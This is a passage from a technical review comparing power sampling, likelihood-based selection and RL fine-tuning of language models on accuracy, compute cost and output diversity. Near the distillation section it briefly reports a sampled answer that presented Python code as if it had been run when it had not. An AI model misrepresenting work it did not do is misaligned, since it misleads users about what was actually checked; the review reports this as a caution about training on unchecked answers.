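where both probabilities depend on the text so far. As in the derivation of the tilted distribution, the average total cost of an answer equals KL(q ‖ π) − log Z, where π is the power distribution and Z its normalising sum, so minimising the cost brings q as close as possible to π. Training requires no correct answers.

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 10 questions.
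2. For every token, the program adds up the costs from that token to the end of the answer, since earlier costs can't depend on it.
3. It subtracts the average of the same sum over the other 31 answers to the question. This leave-one-out comparison reduces noise and gives the method the "LOO" in its name.
4. It makes tokens with lower costs than the comparison more probable, and tokens with higher costs less probable.

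The model always samples at a temperature of 1/α, so it begins as an ordinary low-temperature sampler. A small set of added weights has to learn only the lookahead correction that *Scalable Power Sampling* estimates from rollouts. Training took 200 steps at each of α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 256,000 answers.

An advantage of this design is that the training objective shows whether the model is getting closer to the target, but not how far away it still is, because Z is unknown. On the question where Power-SMC's likelihoods barely changed with α, Power-RLOO's rose with α, as they should.

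Power-RLOO had the best results on both MATH500 and GPQA with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it scored three points below Power-SMC on MATH500 and close to ordinary sampling on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues conclude that matching the power distribution helps only when the base model is already fairly well suited to the task. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it is based on two models that trained successfully and one that didn't, all with the same random seed.

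They also write that choosing by average log-probability beats even Power-RLOO on GPQA, an error that favours their argument. In their own measurements, Power-RLOO scored higher for both models that trained successfully, with 41.0% against 36.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 29.2% against 28.7% for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The Phi gap is negligible. The Qwen gap is about nine questions out of 198, and each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.5 points if the model answered each question once. Still, the most faithful method had the highest score on both tests with Qwen, which weakens the claim that faithfulness to the target has no value.

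### Why the likeliest answers are short

With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, Power-RLOO collapsed to very short answers. Total log-probability favours short texts, as it did when Chen and colleagues ranked programs. A base model can still give long solutions more total probability than short ones, because there are so many of them. The power distribution removes much of that advantage because it raises each text's probability to a power, which favours individually likely texts over large groups of unlikely ones.

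Suppose a model gives a bare answer 1% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely full solutions. At α = 1.5, the bare answer has half the probability, and at α = 2 it has 99%. If the question needs working out, the bare answer is probably a guess.

This makes a less accurate sampler look better. Talwar and colleagues observe that Power-SMC and best-of-N avoid the collapse because they don't reach the power distribution. Karan and Du's answers to MATH500 were slightly longer on average than the base model's, which they describe as a natural result of their procedure. This may be because they used a different Qwen model, or because their chain rarely finds the very short answers that the exact target might favour.

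The simplest remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, best-of-N solved 67.2% of problems when choosing by this average and 62.6% when choosing by the total, which was slightly worse than a single low-temperature sample. Huang and colleagues also found that averaging generally gave larger improvements. However, averaging changes the target, because a distribution tilted by the average log-probability is no longer a power distribution.

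Averaging can also favour long responses. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that tokens become more likely towards the end of a response, probably because the model has more preceding text to base its predictions on. A long response therefore tends to have a higher average likelihood, even if the extra text adds nothing.

Another remedy is to start from an instruction-tuned model, which has already learned how long a proper answer should be. Both instruction-tuned models completed Power-RLOO training without collapsing. Bare answers are less of a danger if the model almost never writes them, but a large enough α can still make them dominant.

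### When sharpening spoils a majority vote

Sharpening can make each sampled answer more likely to be correct and still worsen a majority vote (self-consistency). In the example with three correct solutions, the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 at α = 1 and the most likely wrong answer has 0.14, so a vote over many samples picks the correct one. At α = 4, the correct answer rises to 0.44, but the wrong answer rises to 0.56, so the vote picks the wrong one.

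Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in practice. They tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on coding, competition mathematics and university physics. For each problem, they drew eight ordinary samples and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each sample by p(x)³, which corresponds to α = 4. For code, they measured how similar the programs were to one another instead of using a vote.

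The weighting lowered the score in seven of nine cases, including all six in mathematics and physics. The largest drop was for Nemotron-4B on competition mathematics, from 34.1% to 15.7%, which is below the 21.5% solved with a single sample. The other two models' scores rose on code.

In one representative case, the average probability of a correct answer rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but its average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. Yang and colleagues also blame the fixed power α, which changes the distribution much more for questions whose answers vary widely in log-probability.

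These results come from a weighted vote among eight ordinary samples, not a vote among fresh samples from the power distribution. With weights as steep as p(x)³, the likeliest sample often decides the result by itself. The vote is then close to choosing the text with the highest total log-probability, which also favours short answers. Yang and colleagues compared a weighted vote with repeated sampling on another test, and the two agreed on 99.55% of questions. However, the texts in that comparison came from Power-SMC, so it doesn't validate weighting ordinary samples.

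A vote among sharpened samples can also do well, as Xiao and colleagues' adaptive method did on MATH500. The method's rule for lowering α may prevent some of the damage.

Yang and colleagues' fix ranks the eight texts by likelihood and gives the likelier ones somewhat more weight, levelling off near the top. No text can count more than 2.7 times as much as another. Compared with an equal vote, this improved five of the nine scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points, left one unchanged and lowered three by at most 1.0. The fix removes most of the harm but is only slightly better than an equal vote.

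*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) instead applies the power to each final answer's total probability, summed over all the texts that reach that answer. In the example, the correct answer's share at α = 4 would be 95% instead of 44%. As α grows, the method approaches a majority vote. It requires a program to match final answers, which is harder for essays or code. It also can't help on questions where the most common answer is wrong. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies this limit for any method that only concentrates probability on a model's existing answers.

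### Selecting likely text without exact sampling

Defenders of likelihood can accept most of these criticisms. Huang and colleagues never required exact samples from a power distribution, because they aimed to find texts with high self-reward. If a rough search finds better answers than ordinary sampling, it is useful whatever its long-run distribution.

Tomihari and Sato provide good evidence for this reply. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, one low-temperature sample was correct 68.3% of the time, and one answer from Karan and Du's sampler was correct 71.4% of the time. Drawing four low-temperature samples and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability gave 75.6%. This method uses between a third and a half as many tokens as Karan and Du's, and a program can generate all four samples at once.

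Fine-tuning the model on the sampler's answers to 500 other problems raised the share it solved with ordinary sampling from 50.8% to 64.3%. At low temperature, the fine-tuned model solved 72.2%. Unlike Power-RLOO, this training used only texts that an approximate sampler had found, so it gave the model no examples of the very short answers that the sampler missed.

Even in these experiments, likelihood doesn't fully explain accuracy. The low-temperature samples had a slightly higher average log-probability per token than Karan and Du's samples but were correct less often. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's sampler also beat likelihood-based best-of-N in most comparisons when both could generate a similar number of tokens, which suggests that revising an answer helps more than selection alone.

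Accepting this reply means giving up the main theoretical argument for these samplers, that running them for longer brings them closer to a desirable target. If the exact target favours bare guesses, they have to stop early, and the theory doesn't determine when. Someone with a few dozen questions and known answers can check whether likelihood is a useful guide by drawing several answers to each question and comparing the likelihoods of the correct and wrong ones. The comparison has to stay within each question, since easy questions would otherwise make likelihood look better than it is.

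## How does it compare with reinforcement learning fine-tuning?

Karan and Du compared their sampler directly with RL fine-tuning. They ran three models with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and their sampler for the power distribution. They also tested a copy of each model after GRPO training on the MATH training problems. Every method gave one final answer per question. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

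| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
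| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

GRPO scored 3 to 4 points higher than the sampler on MATH500 with the two Qwen models. The sampler recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, but low temperature alone recovered 67% of it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 54% with Qwen2.5-7B. The repeated revisions, which make the sampler slow, added only 5.8 and 7.8 points over low temperature, respectively.

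The sampler's largest lead over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5, is misleading. GRPO training had damaged the model, lowering its score from 21.3% to 13.4%. That drop accounts for 7.9 points of the lead and low temperature for another 37.2, which leaves 14.7 for the rest of the sampler. In one failed task, the GRPO model was supposed to keep the strings that start with a given prefix, but its code looked for the prefix twice in a row. GRPO had barely improved Phi-3.5 even on MATH500, so these results don't show what a successful training run would achieve.

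The GRPO models were also trained only on mathematics, so their HumanEval and GPQA scores measure how well that training transfers to other subjects. A developer who wanted a model to program better would train it on programs and unit tests. Mathematical training does sometimes transfer well. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, GRPO raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's HumanEval score from 41.5% to 52.4%, while the best sampler reached 48.7%.

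Azizi and colleagues report that their weighted-population sampler scores 78.1% on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, 22 points above GRPO. But their GRPO figure is identical to the one Karan and Du reported using a different test setup. Much of the lead probably comes from this difference, since even the model without GRPO fine-tuning beat that figure in Azizi and colleagues' setup.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to general requests, Karan and Du's sampler scored 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than GRPO. With Phi-3.5, low-temperature sampling scored higher than both.

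Later samplers came within about 2 to 3 points of GRPO on MATH500 for the same Qwen models. A majority vote over 16 ordinary samples scored 78.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about the same as the 78.5% for GRPO's single answers, but it was 7 points behind GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B.

Sampling and training can also be combined. *Scalable Power Sampling* applied its sampler to the GRPO-trained DeepSeek model and raised its scores from 49.2% to 50.2% on MATH500, from 52.4% to 54.9% on HumanEval and from 33.3% to 36.4% on GPQA. Sampling the same model at low temperature instead lowered its MATH500 score to 41.2%. The small gains suggest that GRPO had already done much of what these samplers do.

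The models in these comparisons have at most 7 billion parameters. Sampling also improved the largest model in the same study, Qwen2.5-32B, from 57.7% to 74.8% on MATH500 and from 39.2% to 79.3% on HumanEval. The study had no RL-trained version of that model for comparison.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Overall scores don't show which changes in a model's behaviour make it more accurate. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated this by changing individual tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They then tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

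Their main tool, RL-Replace, runs the base model and the RL model on the same partial text. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It finds the most likely next token under each model.
2. If the two tokens are the same, it samples the next token from the base model at a temperature of 0.6.
3. If they differ, it writes the RL model's token.

The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions. Borrowing the RL model's tokens there recovered nearly all the benefit of training.

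| Method | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL-Replace | 18.44% | 91% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 100% |

The result also held on MATH500, where RL-Replace recovered at least 86% of the gain for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) had found a similar result with a rule that switches models when the KL divergence between their next-token distributions exceeds a set threshold.

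A token borrowed from the RL model can change everything after it, because the base model continues from the altered text. RL-Replace's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the RL model's and almost twice as long as the base model's.

Every RL-Replace answer began with "Alright", so the team forced that word and let the base model write the rest. Forcing the word recovered 35% of the gain. The exact share is uncertain, because the base model's score varied by about two points between runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%. The later borrowed tokens added 5.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.6.

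The RL model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, often before checking its work. Forcing the base model to imitate this by writing "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.48%. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed all 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% involved openings, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re".

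A classifier that used mainly the base model's confidence could identify the positions where training had changed the next-token distribution most. Given one such position and one other, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. A sampler can therefore use uncertainty to decide where to intervene, but the base model's preferred token at those positions is often not the useful one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Karan and Du's sampler on the base models. On MATH500 it recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain, far less than in the original experiments. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues used a baseline sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which already provides some of the benefit of sharpening, while Karan and Du measured gains from unmodified sampling.

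On AIME, the sampler brought no consistent gain. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 9.58% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.00% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling, but taking the most likely token at every step gave 13.33%. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored below ordinary sampling in both years.

The sampler also produced more broken responses. The share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a search for likely text tends to keep it.

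Other forms of power sampling may still help on hard problems. The team kept the original 16 blocks and ten revisions per block but used a higher length limit. Each block could be up to 512 tokens long instead of 192, so each part of the text received fewer revisions. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2026 and found gains over low-temperature sampling, especially when the sampler cut the text at sudden increases in entropy.

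### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Researchers often describe RL fine-tuning as sharpening. Narrowly, this means the trained model resembles the base model's power distribution. More broadly, it means training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

Karan and Du give some evidence for the narrow claim. On MATH500, the GRPO model's answers were concentrated where the base model's likelihood was highest. On AIME, however, sharpening the base distribution did not reproduce the RL gain, which is evidence against the claim.

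Length may explain part of the difference. Training doubled the length of answers to AIME problems, while the power distribution tends to favour short texts. Azizi and colleagues also found that strong sharpening from the first token tended to end reasoning early in Qwen3-4B, which was already trained in extended reasoning. Low temperature reduced the model's HumanEval accuracy from 46.8% to 40.8%, while their sampler, which increases sharpening gradually, reached 50.6%.

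The broader claim fits the evidence better. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in RL-Replace's answers, and a single opening word improved its accuracy by about a third. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier findings that RL's changes are sparse and concentrated where the next token is uncertain.

Experiments with poor rewards or little training data also suggest that reinforcement learning fine-tuning can improve a model by making it use knowledge it already has. Talwar and colleagues cite work in which mathematical reasoning improved even when the reward was only weakly or negatively related to correctness. In another study they cite, training on one example achieved most of the gain usually attributed to training on thousands. Such training could hardly provide enough information to teach a model mathematics.

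Tomihari and Sato describe conflicting results from comparisons that allow many attempts per problem, and the question is still unresolved. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models can overtake RL-trained ones, while Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that the RL model can stay ahead after prolonged training. The result may also depend on the RL algorithm. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) finds that standard GRPO makes the model's choices much less varied, while a version that uses only the negative updates avoids this. It also finds that the performance ceiling depends on the base model.

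Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle the base model could write any answer that a trained model can. But an answer that would take a billion attempts to find is unavailable in practice, so it is more useful to ask how many attempts the base model would need. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish that RL creates reasoning the base model lacks, and RL-Replace can't settle the matter because it uses both models.

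### Reward gained per nat

RL-Replace has a very large KL divergence from the base model, despite the 4% figure. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Where the models agree, RL-Replace samples exactly as the base model does, so the divergence is zero. Where they disagree, it always writes one particular token, which adds −log p, where p is the base model's probability for that token. This token is not the base model's first choice, so p is at most 0.5 and each borrowed token adds at least 0.69 nats. An average answer contains about 249 borrowed tokens, which puts RL-Replace at least 172 nats from the base model.

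Very little of that distance is necessary for accuracy. Suppose the base model solves every problem 10% of the time. A policy could raise this to 19.3% by making correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, without changing the relative probabilities within either group. Its divergence would be

0.193 · log(0.193 / 0.10) + 0.807 · log(0.807 / 0.90),

or about 0.04 nats. Nearly all of RL-Replace's divergence therefore comes from changes in wording, length and method that an ideal policy would not need. Some of these changes may still be a practical way to reach correct answers, because a network can't simply recognise the correct texts in advance.

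In a separate run of the AIME experiment, at least one of four answers from the base model was correct on 20.8% of problems, compared with 19.8% accuracy for single answers from the RL model. With a perfect checker to pick out the correct answers, best-of-4 would therefore have scored 20.8% while moving at most 0.64 nats from the base model. But it would need the checker for every new problem, whereas the RL model used it only during training.

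Comparisons with learned reward models are less extreme, although RL still used more KL divergence than best-of-N in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* cites an earlier result that the gain in true reward grows with the square root of the KL for both methods, so doubling the gain would take four times the KL.

Some comparisons also determine KL divergence differently for the two methods. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calculates it from N for best-of-N but measures it for a model trained with Proximal Policy Optimization. Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-N formula gives only an upper bound, so the comparison puts best-of-N at a disadvantage when the formula overestimates the divergence.

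In theory, RL with a KL penalty should be at least as efficient as best-of-N, because its ideal result is the tilted distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* derives the gap between the two:

KL(best-of-N ‖ tilted) = KL(best-of-N ‖ base) − (mean reward of best-of-N) / β + log Z.

For best-of-4 in the toy case at β = 1, this is 0.57 − 1.71 + 1.23, or about 0.08 nats before the terms are rounded. Best-of-N is close to the ideal there, so RL has little room to do better. Trained models are inefficient mostly because of how training approximates the ideal.

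*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that some of this inefficiency is avoidable. It trains Qwen3-4B with RL, then trains a second model to imitate the result. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the second model performed about as well as the first but stayed closer to the starting point. With a coefficient of 0.01, its best performance was higher than the first model's.

### What the extra computation costs

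RL fine-tuning requires a lot of computation up front, but each answer then takes only one ordinary run of the model. Steering requires little or no computation up front but adds some for every question. Which method uses less computation in total depends on how many questions people ask.

On MATH500, Karan and Du's sampler uses roughly nine times as much compute as ordinary sampling. They compare this with one epoch of GRPO (one pass through the training problems) with eight answers per problem, which takes a similar amount of compute if the training and test sets are the same size. But a trained model can then answer new questions with only the compute of ordinary sampling, so the comparison also depends on the number of questions.

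We can calculate a rough break-even point from their figures. The MATH training set has 7,500 problems, so with 16 answers per problem and 671 tokens per answer, one epoch generates about 80 million tokens. Learning from a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating it, so the whole epoch, including generation, takes as much computation as generating about 322 million tokens.

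The sampler generates about 6,000 tokens to answer one question, while the GRPO model generates 671. Each question therefore costs about 5,330 tokens more with the sampler, and one epoch of training pays for itself after

322,000,000 / 5,330 ≈ 60,000 questions.

The same calculation gives very different results for other methods.

| Method | Tokens generated per question | Questions that cost as much as one GRPO epoch |
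|---|---|---|
| Best of four low-temperature answers | 2,400 | 186,000 |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 11,000 | 31,000 |
| Weighted population of 64 texts | 43,500 | 7,500 |

Training for ten epochs would multiply the last column by ten. The table also assumes that every generated token takes the same GPU time. Generating many texts in parallel uses a GPU more efficiently than revising one text repeatedly, so the table overstates the relative GPU time of the weighted population.

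Training for harder problems takes much more compute. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 460 steps, with eight answers to each of 128 problems per step, or about 471,000 answers in total. The median answer grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens during training. If answers averaged 3,000 tokens, the run took as much compute as generating about 5.7 billion tokens.

The sampler also uses more computation on such problems, because its computation per token grows with the length of the answer. For a 3,248-token answer in blocks of 512, the fuller formula estimates that the sampler uses about 63,000 tokens, compared with 6,504 for an answer from the RL model. After about 100,000 questions, the RL model would have used less computation in total, including its training. But this assumes that the two methods are equally accurate, and on AIME the sampler gained almost nothing, so it would be a poor choice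 for any number of questions.

Steering is clearly cheaper for someone with a few hundred questions and a suitable base model. Training is the better choice for a service that answers millions of similar questions and has a reliable reward. Training also requires problems with known answers and, as the Phi-3.5 results show, often several attempts to find settings that work. Steering can be useful when a new model comes out or the task changes often, because each change could require another training run.

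### Training a model to imitate the sampler

A developer can avoid the extra computation per question by running the sampler on a set of prompts and training a model on its answers. Tomihari and Sato call this power self-distillation. The resulting model generates text in the ordinary way, so the extra computation is done only once, to train it.

Let π be the power distribution and q the student, the model in training. The usual RL objective minimises KL(q ‖ π), which averages over the student's own texts, so the student has to write new answers throughout training. Talwar and colleagues' Power-RLOO works this way. Tomihari and Sato instead minimise the divergence in the other direction:

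KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(x) · log π(x) − Σ π(x) · log q(x).

The first sum doesn't depend on the student. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the second sum, which is the average log-probability that the student gives to texts from π. This is ordinary supervised training on saved examples:

1. The sampler answers each training question, and the program saves the answers.
2. A copy of the base model learns to predict those answers token by token.
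3. The trained copy answers new questions with ordinary or low-temperature sampling.

No step needs a correct answer or a reward model. In practice the answers come from Karan and Du's approximate sampler, so the student learns to imitate that sampler rather than the exact power distribution.

With 500 training questions, the student slightly outscored the sampler on MATH500 at low temperature. Keeping the most likely of four answers raised the student's score from 72.2% to 76.8%. The untrained base model scored only 1.2 points lower with the same selection, so distillation added little for someone willing to generate four answers.

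Tomihari and Sato also prove a guarantee for the student. If the reward is always between 0 and 1, the student's average reward is lower than the power distribution's by at most

√( KL(π ‖ q) / 2 ).

This is a demanding condition for long texts. To guarantee a loss of no more than 5 percentage points, the divergence over a complete answer must be below 0.005 nats. A student can do well with a much larger divergence, as long as the differences don't affect whether its answers are correct.

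Distillation takes little compute compared with GRPO. With one saved answer per question, running the sampler on 500 questions generates about 3 million tokens. Even ten training passes over the answers would add only as much compute as generating about 10 million more. The student would save that much compute after answering roughly 2,500 questions in place of the sampler.

It is probably less accurate than GRPO on mathematics. Karan and Du's GRPO model solved 78.5% of MATH500. Their sampler also scored 3.4 points higher in their experiments than in Tomihari and Sato's, so differences in setup may explain some of the gap. GRPO had the correct answers to the training problems, while the student learned from the sampler's answers, right or wrong. One of the sampler's answers on MATH500 was correct but presented Python code as if it had been run, when it had not. Training on unchecked answers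 can pass on behavior like this, along with any mistakes.

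## What happens to the diversity of the outputs?

Researchers use the word "diversity" for three properties, and one can rise while another falls. The first is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different texts. The second is pass@k, which measures how many problems the model can solve with k attempts at each. The third is the variety of ideas or styles that a reader would notice.

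A model can have high entropy without ever solving the problem or offering more than one idea, for example if it writes one wrong solution in a million different wordings. If it always writes the same correct proof, its entropy is zero but its pass@k is perfect. Someone with a reliable checker mostly cares about pass@k, while someone looking for story plots cares about how many different ideas the model offers.

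### Entropy in the toy case

The effective number of outputs is the exponential of the entropy over complete texts. It is 4 if four answers are equally likely and 1 if the model always gives the same answer.

| Distribution in the toy case | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers | Chance that four outputs include D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.14 | 3.1 | 19% |
| Tilted, β = 4 | 1.26 | 3.5 | 30% |
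| Tilted, β = 1 | 1.35 | 3.8 | 75% |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.2 | Over 99.9% |
| Best-of-4 | 1.22 | 3.4 | 56% |
| Filtered, reward of 2 or more | 0.56 | 1.8 | 68% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.04% |

Mild tilting raises the entropy here because the reward favours answers that the base model rarely writes, which evens out the probabilities. If the reward favoured the most likely answer, tilting would lower the entropy from the start. A fall in entropy doesn't necessarily make the outputs worse, since entropy is low both in the last row, where the model almost never produces the best answer, and at β = 0.25, where it nearly always does.

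### Outputs with equal rewards

The tilted distribution multiplies texts with equal rewards by the same factor, so it keeps their base proportions. This is useful for anyone who wants several different good answers. If G is a set of such texts, the probability of a text x, given that the output falls in G, is the same as under the base model:

π(x | G) = p(x) / p(G) = p(x | G).

Tilting changes the probability that the output falls in G but not the relative probabilities of the outputs within G, so the entropy within G also stays the same. If G is the set of correct answers under a right-or-wrong checker, every correct solution method keeps its original share of the correct answers.

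Tilting also can't lower pass@k at any k when the reward is right-or-wrong, because the tilted distribution solves each problem at least as often as the base model does. If RL fine-tuning lowers pass@k on the problems it trains on, the cause is the training process, not the ideal solution to its objective.

The power distribution does not have this property. Within the same set G,

π(x | G) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α,

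where the sum runs over the texts y in G. If the base model writes one correct proof a hundred times as often as another, α = 4 raises the ratio to 100 million. The power distribution is itself a tilted distribution, but its reward is the log-probability, so two equally correct texts have different rewards unless they are equally likely.

Sharpening can still raise pass@k by removing scattered mistakes. In the earlier example with three correct solutions and one wrong but likely one, ten draws include a correct answer 97% of the time at α = 1, 99.98% at α = 2 and 99.7% at α = 4, but only 13% at α = 16.

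### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models solve more problems than their base models when each has one attempt, but fewer when each has many. They concluded that current RL training mainly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B on their 120 AIME problems. The table also includes their method RL-Replace, which takes about 4% of tokens from the RL model. All figures are percentages.

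| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model | RL-Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The RL model's lead lasts until about 64 attempts and is gone by 256. With Qwen3-8B, the base model finishes slightly ahead, at 68.3% to the RL model's 66.8%. In both cases, the base model catches up with the RL model but doesn't clearly overtake it.

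Some of the catching up may come from lucky guesses. A program that picked AIME answers at random from the 1,000 possibilities would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 tries. A model with more varied wrong answers gets more of these lucky guesses, which count as correct because the checker tests only the final number.

At 256 attempts, RL-Replace beats the RL model by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Its 5.9-point lead over the base model is less certain because the confidence interval includes zero. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer, with a 92% chance of using the RL model, matched RL-Replace's single-attempt accuracy but reached only 61.5% at 256 attempts. Changing the RL model's temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 did not help either. The RL model's token choices are therefore compatible with more variety than that model produces alone, although RL-Replace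 has to run both models at every token.

In the same experiment, RL reduced the variety of final answers much less than the variety of openings. Among 16 answers to a problem, the average number of distinct openings, counting the first 300 characters, fell from 15.6 for the base model to 3.2 for the RL model, while the number of distinct final answers fell from 9.4 to 8.0. Forcing every answer from the base model to begin with "Alright" made the openings more uniform and raised pass@16 from 30% to 35%.

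### Does power sampling keep its variety?

Karan and Du argue that their sampler matches RL's single-answer accuracy without losing diversity. They plotted pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three tests. On MATH500, their sampler scored higher than GRPO at every k greater than 1, and higher than the base model until the two curves met at large k.

The other two tests are weaker evidence. On GPQA, random guessing among four options would find the right answer within 16 tries 99% of the time. On HumanEval, GRPO beat the base model until k = 16. Karan and Du also lowered α from 4 to 1.67 for this plot because that gave slightly better results at small k.

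They also point out that their sampler's answers vary more in likelihood than GRPO's. But that comparison pools answers to all the MATH500 problems. A sampler that always gave the same answer to a given problem could still show a wide spread, because some problems have likelier answers than others.

Zhang and colleagues got a different result with Qwen3-4B-Base. Over eight runs on MATH500, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once (a pass@8 of 80.0%), while ordinary sampling solved 408 (81.6%). Power sampling was still more accurate on single answers. Ordinary sampling solved ten problems that power sampling never did, and power sampling solved two that ordinary sampling never did. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the small loss is probably real.

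One version, tested on AIME, revised the text only where a classifier predicted that RL training would have changed the model most. It solved 24.2% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 30.0% for ordinary sampling, although their single-answer accuracy was almost the same.

These results show that the sampler's advantage on repeated attempts doesn't hold in every setting. They don't directly contradict Karan and Du's results, because the models differ and Zhang and colleagues drew their ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.6. Every run of an exact sampler would draw from the same sharp distribution. An approximate sampler may keep more variety because each run starts from a new draft and never moves far from it. If so, running it for longer could reduce the variety.

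Talwar and colleagues tested the target more directly with Power-RLOO, which fine-tunes a model to match the power distribution. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, pass@k fell as α rose, but at the mildest setting, α = 1.5, it was higher at large k than the unsharpened model's. This fits the example with three correct solutions, where mild sharpening removes scattered errors but strong sharpening removes alternative solutions. Talwar and colleagues attribute the gain to latent knowledge that the model rarely uses.

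Power-SMC had a poor pass@k in the same experiment, but the comparison was unfair. The k answers came from the final population of a single run, whose members share most of their ancestors. Answers from independent runs would have been more varied, but each run needs its own population of 64 texts, which Talwar and colleagues considered too much computation.

### How training narrows answers to unsolved problems

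In principle, a model's answers to problems it never solves should stay as varied as before, because GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of wrong answers.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B with RL and counted every training problem solved at any point. They compared this with the number of problems solved by drawing the same number of samples from the unchanged model. RL solved more problems early on, but eventually solved fewer than plain sampling. It also produced fewer distinct answers to the problems it had not yet solved.

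They explain this as a loss of diversity that spreads from some problems to others. All problems share one set of weights, so when a model learns to answer consistently on problems it can solve, it also becomes more consistent on the others, where it is consistently wrong. The comparison used the training problems, so a failure to generalise to new questions can't explain the result. The ideal solution to the objective can't explain it either, because that solution never lowers the success rate on any problem.

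A steering method avoids this transfer because it doesn't change the model's weights, so sampling an answer to one question doesn't affect the answers to any other.

### Open-ended writing

Creative writing has no set of correct answers to count, so researchers compare the texts themselves. West and Potts (2025) reported that base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity. Aligned models are those trained to follow instructions and human preferences.

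In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much diversity is lost at each stage of training. They used the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, which include a saved copy from each stage. They scored the diversity of poems as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs, measured with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised training on example replies, and to 10.8% after further training on human preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came from the supervised stage.

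Part of the remaining loss may come from the people who supply the preferences. Suppose that they like familiar text, so that the reward is the true quality plus a · log p(x), where a measures this typicality bias. Putting that reward into the tilted distribution gives

π(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + a/β) · exp(quality/β).

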